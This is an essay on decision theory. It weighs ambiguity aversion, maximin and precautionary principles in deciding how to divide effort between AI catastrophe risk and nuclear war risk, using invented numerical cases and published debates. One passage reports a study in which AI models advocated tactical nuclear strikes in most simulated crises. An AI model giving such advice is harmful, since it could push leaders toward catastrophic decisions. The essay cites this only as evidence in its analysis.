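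Someone who follows a worst-case rule accepts the precautionary principle only when the uncertainty concerns the threat. If the uncertainty concerns the remedy, she may well treat it as a reason to do nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but it would also harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5.

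| | The additive saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin, which compares worst outcomes, favours leaving the lake alone, because −12 is better than −17. Minimax regret favours using the additive, because the largest regret is 5 with it and 7 without it. Hansson thinks leaving the lake alone is the precautionary choice, but others prefer the regret rule because it gives some weight to missed benefits.

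The trigger claim is much stronger. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* discusses a version of the principle that applies whenever there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity could cause a catastrophe. The maxmin rule does not imply this version, because it requires probabilities and weighs the drawbacks of precautions. Suppose the highest probability a chooser admits for some catastrophe is one in 100,000, and a ban would remove the danger but reduce the value of the world from 100 to 99.5. Removing the danger adds at most 0.001 in expected value, so she would allow the activity. She would support the ban if her credal set included a probability of 1 for the catastrophe, but a plausible mechanism does not by itself show that it should.

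The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated an even stricter principle, which rules out any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently bad outcome. In the invented case, it would rule out AI work, nuclear work and doing nothing, because each leaves some chance of catastrophe.

Ambiguity aversion supports the priority claim more directly than the other two. The whole-outcome maxmin rule implies it when the top of the probability range is above the best estimate and the work does at least as much good where the danger is greater. The difference-making version doesn't imply it, because it uses the probabilities under which the work achieves least.

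*What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* offers a related argument about *ruin*, meaning harm from which a system cannot recover: as uncertainty increases, so does the scope for harm. This is true, but the scope for good luck increases as well. A range of 4% to 6% and a range of 0% to 10% may both average 5%, and an expected-value maximiser treats them alike. The maxmin rule uses 6% in one case and 10% in the other. (With climate change, greater uncertainty can also raise the *expected* damage, if damage grows faster than temperature. When the only outcomes are survival and extinction, there is no such effect.)

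### Gardiner's core principle

Comparing worst outcomes can lead to absurd choices. If one option yields 6 or 7 and another yields 5 or 15, maximin selects the first, even when the second is 99% likely to yield 15. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting maximin to cases that meet conditions he adapted from John Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them, they are:

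1. Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or such knowledge is extremely insecure.
2. The people choosing care relatively little about doing better than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) reports that philosophers increasingly defend precautionary principles of this kind for possible catastrophes. Some doubt that one formula can express what precaution requires. *There is no core to precaution* argues that navigators' varied practices match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does.

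AI catastrophe clearly meets the condition about probabilities. Nuclear war arguably does too, since eighty years without one is consistent with most estimates of the risk.

The condition about gains is harder to meet. If governments ruled out an AI catastrophe by banning the most capable AI systems, they would also give up whatever medicines and wealth those systems would have produced. A healthy person with a comfortable income may not mind much, but someone with a disease that AI might help cure will mind a great deal. Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On that reading, AI meets the condition if extinction is one of those outcomes, however large the benefits.

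The main supposed benefit of nuclear weapons is deterrence, which is itself protection against a terrible war. A believer in deterrence wouldn't describe this as a small gain above a guaranteed minimum. She would argue that abolishing the weapons guarantees nothing, because a country might secretly rebuild them or start a large conventional war.

Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, so both dangers meet the third condition. Both also seem realistic enough to meet the fourth, although the case is stronger for a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions than for one that kills everybody.

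Gardiner's principle might support a ban on dangerous AI systems, and perhaps the abolition of nuclear weapons, but it cannot rank the next unit of work on AI risk against the next unit on nuclear risk. Buying insurance, for example, which Gardiner discusses, guarantees the buyer an acceptable minimum. A unit of work on either danger does not. Extinction remains possible whatever a funder does, so maximin treats all of her options as equally good.

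The philosopher Greg Bognar objects that Gardiner's principle is redundant because, where it applies, people would reach the same decisions by treating the possible outcomes as equally probable and maximising expected utility. Defenders reply that ignorance of the probabilities is no reason to think they are equal. Bognar's method also does not help rank AI risk against nuclear war. If catastrophe and survival are equally probable for each danger, both have a 50% probability of catastrophe, and the two programmes tie.

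### Precautions against opposite dangers

Precautions can also be dangerous. Turner and Hartzell report a version of this objection from the philosopher Neil Manson, who considers a principle that requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is possible. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because disbelief might bring eternal punishment. But there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, any precaution might lead to a catastrophe.

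The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar objection to principles that require regulation of every possible risk. Regulation creates risks too, so these principles forbid both regulating and not regulating. Defenders usually reply that most precautionary principles apply only to serious threats, and that the dangers of action and inaction are rarely equal. For example, a warning label on a food additive does little harm if the additive turns out to be safe.

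The dangers of taking precautions and of doing nothing are more evenly matched for AI than for climate change. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon argues for strong measures against climate change on the grounds that unnecessary precautions would waste money, while doing nothing could make human survival very difficult or impossible. The same argument would work for AI only if wasted money were the worst result of slowing it down. But slower progress might also delay defences against engineered diseases or attacks on computer networks.

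AI could also increase the risk of nuclear war by giving leaders bad advice, leaving them less time to decide, or helping one country find another's missile submarines. It could reduce the risk by helping officers recognise false alarms or inspectors verify a treaty. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, mentions an analysis in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. Lohn notes that the study modelled the two-sided rivalry of around 1958 to 1962, and that nobody knows how far leaders would defer to AI in a real crisis. The result is a reason to keep such systems away from launch decisions, but it does not show whether AI makes nuclear war more likely on balance.

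The next example uses invented numbers to show how this uncertainty can change a worst-case decision. A government must decide whether to slow AI development, and it considers two theories. Under the first, AI increases the risk of nuclear war. Under the second, AI prevents most of the nuclear wars that would otherwise happen.

| | AI risk | Nuclear risk | Expected value of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
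| First theory, go ahead | 10% | 2% | 88.2 |
| First theory, slow down | 5% | 1% | 94.05 |
| Second theory, go ahead | 1% | 2% | 97.02 |
| Second theory, slow down | 0.5% | 12% | 87.56 |

In this case, ambiguity aversion counts against slowing down, the policy that most people would call precautionary. The maxmin rule favours going ahead, because the lowest expected value is 88.2 for going ahead and 87.56 for slowing down. An expected-value maximiser who gives the first theory a weight of 80% would slow down, because the averages are about 90.0 for going ahead and 92.8 for slowing down.

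Maxmin does give an answer, so it avoids the paralysis that Sunstein describes. But a small change in the numbers can change that answer. If the 12% were 11%, slowing down would have a lowest expected value of about 88.6 and would be the maxmin choice.

### How the link affects the ranking

A similar calculation applies to a funder's next unit of effort. Suppose a unit spent on slowing AI removes 1% of the AI risk but increases the nuclear risk by some proportion, while a unit of nuclear work removes 1% of the nuclear risk and has no effect on the AI risk. The highest admitted nuclear risk is still 2%. The table gives the increase in nuclear risk at which slowing AI stops being the best option under maxmin, and the increase at which it becomes worse than doing nothing.

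| Highest AI probability admitted | Slowing AI ties with nuclear work | Slowing AI ties with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 404% | 405% |

Someone who thinks the AI risk could be as high as 90% would still slow AI down even if each unit of effort quadrupled the nuclear risk, while someone who puts the upper limit at 3% should worry about a side effect too small for researchers to measure.

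The link could also be favourable. If slowing AI also reduced the nuclear risk by 1%, it would provide the benefits of both programmes, and its advantage at the 3% level would grow from 1.5:1 to 2.5:1.

If the funder does not know whether slowing AI raises or lowers nuclear risk, a funder following the maxmin rule assumes that it raises it. Suppose AI risk may be as high as 10%, and a unit spent on slowing AI may change nuclear risk by anything from a 5% reduction to a 5% increase. Nuclear work then ranks first under the maxmin rule. An expected-value maximiser who put AI risk at 10% and nuclear risk at 2%, and thought slowing AI equally likely to raise or lower nuclear risk, would ignore that effect and rank slowing AI first by about five to one.

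These figures apply to slowing AI, but much AI safety work has no obvious connection with nuclear war. Better methods for detecting deception in AI systems, for instance, might backfire in other ways, but it is hard to see how they would make nuclear war more likely.

### Plausibility, proportionality and whole options

Defenders of precaution have several replies to the objection about opposite dangers. One is to ignore far-fetched threats. The philosopher David Resnik recommends reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible, and he asks for scientific arguments for their plausibility. This standard excludes Manson's arbitrary catastrophes.

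A precautionary principle doesn't help much when both dangers are plausible, as those from AI and nuclear war are. Raising the standard of evidence could exclude one of them, but this leads to what Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. If the principle applies only to threats backed by good evidence, it no longer covers the uncertain cases people wanted it for.

Another reply appeals to proportionality, which the philosopher Daniel Steel divides into two requirements. *Consistency* means that the principle must not also count against the precaution it recommends. *Efficiency* means choosing the cheapest precaution that passes this test. If a plausible route to catastrophe is enough to count against an activity, slowing AI fails the consistency test because it could plausibly make nuclear war more likely. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions seems to pass and is far cheaper.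 Alan Randall, who has written a book on risk and precaution, adds that people should require less evidence before taking a precaution that will teach them more about the threat. This favors research and monitoring.

Proportionality therefore favours modest measures, but it does not determine how to divide money between AI risk and nuclear risk, because research on AI deception and a better hotline between nuclear powers could both pass Steel's tests.

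The most general reply is to compare whole options, including everything each precaution might cause. Whole-outcome maxmin already does this, and so does Buchak's theory of risk aversion, which she applies to climate policy in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019). People differ in how much risk they are willing to take, and nobody can ask future people for their preferences. Buchak argues that policymakers should therefore assume those people are as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she argues that risk aversion of this kind is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than ambiguity aversion.

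Her rule gives a different answer to the ranking question. In one of her examples, a cautious person weights the better outcome by the square of its probability. With only two outcomes, the value of the world is 100 × *s*², where *s* is the chance of survival. The programme that raises *s* the most still ranks first, so the sceptic with single estimates of 0.5% for AI and 1% for nuclear war still favours nuclear work by two to one. Those estimates put the chance of survival at about 98.5%. Near that level, squaring makes a small increase in *s* worth nearly twice as much as it is to an expected-value maximiser. The rule therefore gives the sceptic reason to spend more on preventing catastrophe, but doesn't strengthen the case for spending it on AI.

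### The dispute over AI policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose using AI extinction probabilities in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they argue that a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for AI.

1. She could extrapolate from similar past events, but nothing similar has happened.
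2. She could derive the probability from a reliable model, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has such a model of technological progress and government.
3. She could ask the sceptic to trust her judgment because of her past forecasts, but success at predicting elections is not evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

A thought experiment supports the third point. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another gives the same answers, except that she never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring method, the better forecaster would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. A good record therefore can't show whether a forecaster's 1% should have been one in a million.

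Narayanan and Kapoor think the published figures are probably too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI researchers or forecasters. They examine possible underestimation in less detail. They also think that those who want to restrict people's freedom must provide the evidence for doing so, and that a government should not restrict it on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

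That argument concerns political legitimacy and does not depend on ambiguity aversion. It is also weaker when applied to a private funder, who restricts nobody's freedom by choosing AI research over nuclear diplomacy, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private decision makers. Estimates of extinction from nuclear war would presumably fail their standard too, because they think a reliable model exists only for extinction by asteroid.

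They recommend that governments, rather than ignore AI risk, choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". This standard resembles difference-making ambiguity aversion, because it requires a policy to do some good even under the lowest estimate.

Suppose the world is worth 100, and a restriction on AI removes 1% of AI risk at a cost of 0.1. Leaving nuclear war aside, the restriction is worth its cost only if AI risk is above 10%, so it fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Someone who follows whole-outcome maxmin and admits estimates up to 90% would adopt it, and so would an expected-value maximiser whose own estimate was above 10%.

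A reader objected beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would probably increase it. The reader also asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful on balance if the risk is *high*. A policy that was helpful whether the risk is low or high would be attractive under nearly any decision rule, but that requirement rules out most expensive measures.

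Much of the case for precaution does not depend on ambiguity aversion. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that if a catastrophe would kill billions of people, even a 1% chance of it justifies drastic policies on a simple cost-benefit calculation, but they dispute the 1% estimate. A precautionary argument from expected value therefore needs some defence of the estimate, though a rough one may be enough when the stakes are so high.

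Irreversibility provides another argument from expected value. If a government can learn more by waiting, an option it can later reverse has extra value, which economists call *quasi-option value*. Suppose releasing a new kind of AI system is worth 10 if it is safe and −100 if it is not, with a 5% chance that it is unsafe. Releasing it now has an expected value of 4.5. If a year's delay lowers the value of the outcome by 1 but will certainly reveal whether the system is safe, waiting is worth 8.5. If the delay reveals nothing, waiting is worth only 3.5. The case for delay depends on whether anyone would use the time to learn something important.

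Steel also argues from history. He examined past decisions about health and the environment and found that harmful delays were common, while excessive precautions were rare and mostly easy to reverse. If officials usually respond too slowly to uncertain dangers, they should correct for this, whatever they think of ambiguity. Narayanan and Kapoor think people err in the opposite direction about AI. Evidence about past forecasts and decisions could help settle this disagreement about which way people's judgments are biased.

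Lohn, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, bases his argument at least partly on ambiguity aversion. He agrees that a single probability describes AI risk poorly, and recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. In his framework, *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, and *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

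Lohn illustrates the difference with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, since you know of only one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might all have stars. If you estimate the probability from only the sides you have seen, it is 1/3.

He warns that great ignorance about AI could produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action". One of his examples is a sceptic who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. Her view might consist of 0.05% evidence for a catastrophe, 49.95% evidence against it and 50% ignorance, which makes the Plausibility just over 50%. An expected-value maximiser who accepted her figures would still use 0.1%, whereas acting on the 50% would be much like following the maxmin rule.

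Plausibility also depends on how one combines experts' judgments. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and another who is 20% certain, with each assigning the rest of their belief to no catastrophe. One standard method treats their disagreement as ignorance and gives a Plausibility of 32%, higher than either expert's figure. Another method gives 4.2%. Lohn acknowledges that such differences are a serious shortcoming.

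Plausibility would not always favour AI work either. Suppose an expert on nuclear extinction reports 0.1% evidence for it, 9.9% against and 90% ignorance. Her probability is 1% by Lohn's formula, but the Plausibility is 90.1%. Someone who consulted only her and the AI sceptic, and acted on Plausibility, would put nuclear work first.

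## Is it reasonable to be averse to ambiguity?

The main argument against ambiguity aversion is that it can lead someone who learns over time to drop a good plan when new evidence arrives, pay to avoid free information, and let money she has already spent affect what she does next. Defenders reply that she can still behave coherently, and that thin evidence doesn't justify the precise probabilities critics want her to use.

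### A planner who changes her mind

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue against treating ambiguity aversion as rational. They count a choice as rational if the chooser would not regret it after having it explained to her, without learning any new facts. Savage and others kept their urn choices on reflection, so those choices seem to meet this standard. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people should also consider what the same preferences lead to in a sequence of decisions. Their 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, contains examples based on an urn with 40 black balls and 80 red or yellow balls in unknown proportions.

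An invented case with the same structure shows how this affects someone dividing effort between AI and nuclear work. Suppose exactly one catastrophe is coming unless somebody prevents it. The chance that it is a nuclear war is known to be one third. Otherwise it is an AI catastrophe, which is either *guarded*, meaning that existing safeguards will stop it, or *unguarded*. Nobody knows how the other two thirds divide between these, so the chance of an unguarded AI catastrophe could be anything from zero to two thirds.

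The planner follows the maxmin rule and has one unit of effort. Spending it all on nuclear work would certainly prevent the war, and spending it all on AI would certainly prevent an unguarded AI catastrophe. Spending half a unit on either would have a 50% chance of success. The world is worth 100 if it survives and 0 otherwise. Before she spends anything, she will learn from a report on AI risk whether the coming catastrophe is the guarded kind.

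| Effort | Nuclear war | Unguarded AI | Guarded AI | Lowest expected value before the report | Lowest expected value if the report rules out guarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to AI | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 | 0 |
| All to nuclear | 100 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Half to each | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Before the report, she plans to give everything to AI. That plan saves the world from both kinds of AI catastrophe, so it has a two-thirds chance of success however that probability is split between the two kinds.

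Suppose the report then rules out the guarded kind. She updates every probability assignment in her credal set in the standard way, and the chance of nuclear war now ranges from one third to one. It is one if all of the AI probability belonged to the guarded kind. Putting all of the effort into AI work might now achieve nothing, so she abandons her plan and moves half of the effort to nuclear work.

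An expected-value maximiser would never do this. The world survives a guarded AI catastrophe however she spends the unit, so ruling it out gives her no reason to change her ranking. This is Savage's *sure-thing principle*. The maxmin planner changes her ranking because the report ruled out the guarded case, which had been a hedge. Before the report, if an unguarded catastrophe was unlikely, a guarded one was likely, so the AI plan did well either way.

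### Four ways to deal with the change of plan

Al-Najjar and Weinstein discuss four responses that other theorists have proposed or allowed for, and think each is at least as bad as the original problem.

The planner might not foresee the change. Suppose she can sign a contract, at no loss, that commits her to splitting the effort equally if the report rules out the guarded kind, while keeping her options open lowers her payoff by 1. She keeps them open because she expects to give everything to AI, which is worth 65.7 after that loss, compared with 50 under the contract. Then the report arrives and she splits the effort anyway, so she ends up with 1 less than the contract would have given her, whichever catastrophe was coming.

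If she does see the change coming, she may refuse to read the report. Reading it would lead her to split the effort, which has a lowest expected value of 50, instead of sticking to AI work, which has one of 66.7. She would give up as much as 16.7 to avoid a free report. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially strange because a lack of reliable information was supposed to be the reason for her caution.

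A third response, from the theorists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, is to adjust the updating so that the original plan remains the best. In this case the planner would have to discard every assignment that gave an unguarded AI catastrophe a chance below one third. She would do so only because those assignments would make her change her plan, since nothing in the report is evidence against them.

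Sticking to a plan can also make past spending matter when it shouldn't. Economics teachers tell students to ignore such *sunk costs*. Suppose the safeguards against the guarded kind don't exist yet, and she can buy them at the start. If they cost 30, her best plan is to buy them and give all her effort to AI, which is worth 36.7 at worst. If they cost 35, her best plan is to do without them and give all her effort to nuclear work, which is worth 33.3 at worst. Once the report has ruled out the guarded kind, the safeguards are useless and any money spent on them is gone. A planner who sticks to her plan still funds AI work if she bought them and nuclear work if she didn't.

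The last response limits the theory to evidence that cannot cause a reversal. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider worked out which evidence qualifies under maxmin. In the invented case, a report that revealed only whether the catastrophe was nuclear or AI could not cause one, and neither could a report that settled everything. A report that ruled out just one kind of AI catastrophe could. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such reports are ordinary, and that people should be able to use a theory of rational choice to decide what to do when they get one. Evidence about AI is usually partial in this way. For example, a safety test may rule out one way for a system to fail and leave the others open.

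### Siniscalchi's defence

Marciano Siniscalchi, an economist at Northwestern University, agrees that failing to foresee one's own change of mind is irrational, because it can leave a person worse off whatever happens. But Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, thinks the other patterns follow from a reasonable choice between three attractive things:

- freedom to have any attitude to ambiguity;
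- *consequentialism*, which means deciding only by what can still happen, and ignoring past costs and possibilities that the evidence has ruled out;
- *dynamic consistency*, which means carrying out the plan that looked best at the start.

Nobody can fully have all three. Expected-value maximisers give up ambiguity aversion. Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency. His planner predicts her later choices and chooses the best plan that she will actually carry out.

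On this account, a planner refuses the report because accepting it would leave the final decision to her later self, who will see things differently, while refusing it lets her carry out her present plan. She doesn't dislike information itself. Siniscalchi compares her to someone who prefers an even chance of 10 to a certain 2. That preference doesn't show a liking for risk, because the gamble also has a higher average payoff.

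If the planner could sign a binding agreement to fund AI work, reading the report would do no harm. A person who can commit herself never loses by receiving free information, because she can commit to ignoring it.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that people sometimes have good reasons to bind themselves, such as deterring an opponent or resisting a craving for cigarettes. They see no such reason here, since the planner can change how she handles uncertainty. Siniscalchi answers that the planner has already had her chance to reconsider, and that if she still has these preferences after full reflection, calling them embarrassing only expresses the critic's own taste.

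The reply shows that an ambiguity-averse planner can be coherent, but it argues less convincingly that she is wise, because she has to restrain a later self who will know more than she does. A foundation could bind itself this way for a single report by signing a grant agreement early. Over decades of AI research, however, it would have to decide in advance how to respond to every possible finding, or accept that later staff will keep changing its plans.

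Siniscalchi has doubts about dropping consequentialism instead. He describes a person who receives the same information in two decision problems and finds it more ambiguous in one than in the other.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer an explanation for people's preference for the known urn. Outside laboratories, the person offering a bet often knows more about it than you do, or can change the odds. Avoiding bets with unknown odds is a good habit at a racecourse or with a used-car dealer, and people carry it over to experiments where nobody is trying to cheat them. If this is right, ambiguity aversion makes sense against a better-informed opponent and is a mistake elsewhere. A funder has some reason to be wary of advocates who choose which figures to publicise, but that is a reason to check the figures, and it applies to advocates for both causes.

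### Thin evidence and precise numbers

The case for ambiguity aversion usually starts with how little evidence some probabilities rest on. Suppose you have tossed one coin a thousand times and got about 500 heads, and a stranger has just handed you another. You may give both coins a 0.5 probability of heads, but you know far more about the first. If you say the probability is exactly 0.5 for the stranger's coin, you seem to be claiming knowledge you don't have, and even more so if you say the probability of AI catastrophe is exactly 0.5%.

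Defenders of precise probabilities answer that the difference between the coins shows in how you would respond to new evidence. Ten heads in a row should hardly change your opinion of the first coin but might change your opinion of the second a good deal. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't explain how to choose the starting probability when there is little evidence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, grant that the standard approach does not answer basic questions such as what makes a belief reasonable. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, survey the alternatives for beliefs that no single probability assignment can express.

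As a defence of ambiguity aversion, the argument runs like this:

1. Beliefs should be no more precise than the evidence supports.
2. The evidence on AI catastrophe, and on nuclear extinction, does not support one precise probability.
3. So a reasonable person may have a range of probabilities for each.
4. Given such a range, it is reasonable to give extra weight to an option's lowest expected value.

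The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. Someone with a range of probabilities could give equal weight to both ends, or could leave some options unranked. She may be justified in not naming a single number when the evidence is thin, but she needs a separate argument for preferring caution.

Rowe and Voorhoeve (2018), in *Egalitarianism under Severe Uncertainty*, argue that when a decision maker cannot assign precise probabilities, as with new medical treatments or climate policy, she may be cautious and give up something to avoid the uncertainty. They then combine this attitude with a concern for equality. Because they argue that caution is *permissible*, their view does not settle how to rank AI risk against nuclear war. One funder might use a high alpha and another a low one, and neither would be making a mistake.

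In *What Is Risk Aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2019) suggest a different account of caution, in which a person can value the chances themselves as well as the outcomes. She might think that raising someone's chance of survival from 0% to 10% matters more than raising it from 80% to 90%.

This can explain a preference for the known urn in Ellsberg's example without a credal set. Suppose she values a chance of winning at its square root. The known urn gives her a 50% chance, which she values at about 0.707. If she thinks the unknown urn is equally likely to offer a 30% or a 70% chance, she values it at the average of the two square roots, about 0.692. She therefore prefers the known urn whichever colour she bets on, although her probability of winning is 0.5 with either urn.

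This works much like the smooth ambiguity model. In the earlier example, where AI risk was either 0.2% (weight 0.8) or 50% (weight 0.2), valuing survival by the square root of its chance raises the effective probability from 10.2% to about 13.2%, which gives AI work slightly more priority. But it is unclear why a good chance of survival should matter apart from survival itself. If humanity dies out, nobody is better off because the odds had been good. A person may still care about chances when deciding for herself, but she needs a further reason to act on that concern when deciding for everyone else.

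### If ambiguity aversion is a mistake

Greaves and MacAskill agree with the critics that ambiguity aversion is irrational. If they are right, the width of the probability range for AI risk has no effect of its own, and a funder should act on the average of the probabilities she thinks possible, weighted by how plausible she finds each one.

This doesn't restore the two-to-one lead for nuclear work in the invented case. The sceptic's 0.5% could be her average or just the figure she finds most plausible, and the two differ greatly when the range is as lopsided as the one for AI. Suppose she gives a weight of 98% to a risk of 0.5% and 2% to a risk of 90%. Her average is then about 2.3%, against a nuclear risk of 1%, so AI work leads by 2.3 to one. If the two possible AI risks are instead 0.1% and 90%, a weight of just over 1% on the higher figure puts AI work ahead.

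The average must also account for what the work achieves. If the same sceptic thought that AI work would accomplish nothing in the world where the risk is 90%, only the 0.5% would count, and nuclear work would again lead by two to one.

Neither discounters nor precautionary funders could then appeal to ambiguity. Discounters would have to show that the high estimates deserve very little weight, and precautionary funders would have to show that the estimates deserve more than about one percent. This disagreement is smaller than the one between maxmin's 441 to one for AI and the sceptic's two to one for nuclear work, and evidence could at least bear on it.

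### Whose attitude should count?

If more than one attitude is permissible, someone choosing on behalf of others has to decide which to use. Buchak considers the giver's own attitude, the attitudes of the people the giver is trying to help, and an objective standard that applies to everyone.

It is natural for a donor to use her own attitude to ambiguity when she spends her own money on her own projects. This is harder to defend when other people's lives are at stake, since two donors with the same evidence could rank the dangers differently just because one is more nervous. A government or a large foundation would need a better reason for its ranking than its decision-makers' temperament.

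The beneficiaries have a stronger claim to be consulted, since they are the ones who will live or die. They also seem to care about the whole outcome. A person threatened by both AI and nuclear war wants to survive, and has little reason to care whether a particular grant saved her. If she is averse to ambiguity at all, deferring to her would therefore tend to support whole-outcome ambiguity aversion over the difference-making kind.

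But almost everyone alive would benefit from preventing either catastrophe, and their attitudes to ambiguity differ. Most of the possible beneficiaries have not been born, and many of them will never exist if prevention fails. We could assume that they are as cautious about ambiguity as anyone could reasonably be, as Buchak does for risk. That would favour something close to maxmin, but only if extreme ambiguity aversion is reasonable, which is still disputed.

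An objective standard would avoid these differences between people. If the standard is neutrality, Greaves and MacAskill's average applies. If it is some fixed degree of caution, somebody has to say how much and why, and nobody has yet given an answer that is generally accepted.

A funder who defers to ordinary people instead needs to know what their attitudes are, especially towards losses.

### Experiments on losses

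Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe ambiguity aversion as ubiquitous in the real world, but the experimental evidence is more mixed. In a typical study of losses, subjects start with some money and choose whether to draw from an urn with known contents or one with unknown contents. They lose part of the money if they draw a particular colour, so adding more colours makes the loss less likely.

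Trautmann and van de Kuilen's 2015 review, *Ambiguity Attitudes*, found that people's attitudes to ambiguity depend on both whether the outcome is a gain or a loss and how likely it is.

| | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Averse to ambiguity | Neutral or attracted to it |
| Loss | Neutral or attracted to it | Averse to ambiguity |

In *Ambiguity Aversion Is Not Universal*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018) then tested gains, losses and mixtures of the two at different likelihoods, with more than 500 participants. They found the usual aversion for moderately likely gains. When they introduced losses or made the outcomes less likely, participants were neutral or preferred the ambiguous option. Even ambiguity aversion for unlikely losses, which matters most to someone who thinks both catastrophes improbable, may therefore be less dependable than the review suggests.

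Where the ambiguity lies in a gamble also seems to matter. In *Ambiguity Aversion with Three Outcomes*, Chen and Schonger ran three online and laboratory experiments on a choice devised by the economist Mark Machina, between one option with ambiguity among the low outcomes and another with ambiguity among the high ones. Several leading theories, including maxmin and the smooth model, predict indifference, but subjects preferred the ambiguity to be among the low outcomes. Because catastrophe is an extremely low outcome, this finding makes it harder to justify maxmin by appealing to what people ordinarily prefer.

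Professionals who price losses seem more cautious. In *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, Cabantous (2007) asked 78 French actuaries to set premiums. They charged more when the probability of a loss was ambiguous than when it was known. When it was ambiguous, they charged more if experts contradicted each other than if experts agreed on an imprecise forecast. For example, they would charge more if one adviser said 1% and another said 3% than if both said "between 1% and 3%".

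A later experiment with American insurers (Cabantous et al., 2011) only partly confirmed this. The insurers again charged more for ambiguous risks than for known ones. They tended to charge more for flood and hurricane insurance when experts disagreed than when they agreed on a range, but less for house fire insurance.

Experts on AI risk mostly hold incompatible views rather than sharing one wide range, with some giving probabilities near zero and others above one half. The French actuaries disliked this kind of conflict. The maxmin and alpha-maxmin rules don't distinguish it from a shared range, because two experts who estimate 1% and 3% produce the same lowest and highest expected values as two who agree on a range of 1% to 3%. If conflict deserves extra caution, these rules understate the priority of AI on the precautionary view.

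However, insurers' prices probably don't show this. An actuary who faces conflicting advice may raise the premium because the firm could go bankrupt, or because she will be blamed if she trusted the wrong adviser. She can also decline to sell the policy, whereas humanity can't avoid exposure to AI or nuclear war. A funder is deciding how to reduce those dangers, not what to charge for bearing them. The experiment on precaution described earlier is closer to the funder's decision, and its subjects spent less on prevention when the probability of the loss was ambiguous.

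If a funder adopted the common pattern, her attitude to ambiguity would depend on how likely she thinks the loss is. Someone who puts AI risk between 40% and 90% faces a likely loss, so she would be neutral towards ambiguity or even attracted to it, and would lean towards the lower part of her range. With an alpha of 0.3, her effective probability would be 55%, compared with 90% under maxmin. She would still rank AI risk far above a nuclear risk of 2%.

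Someone who puts AI risk between 0.1% and 3%, and nuclear risk between 0.5% and 2%, is considering unlikely losses. If she is averse to ambiguity about such losses, as the review suggests, she gives more weight to the top of both ranges and ranks AI first. If she is neutral, with an alpha of 0.5, she still ranks AI first, but only by about 1.2 to one. She ranks nuclear work first only if her alpha is below about 0.29, which would make her strongly attracted to ambiguity.

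The common pattern also doesn't support the discounting view's preference for better-known odds. When the chance of a gain is small, people are often neutral or prefer the bet whose odds they don't know, and a unit of work on either danger has only a small chance of saving the world. Even if AI risk is 90%, a unit that removes 1% of that risk has less than a one in a hundred chance of doing so.
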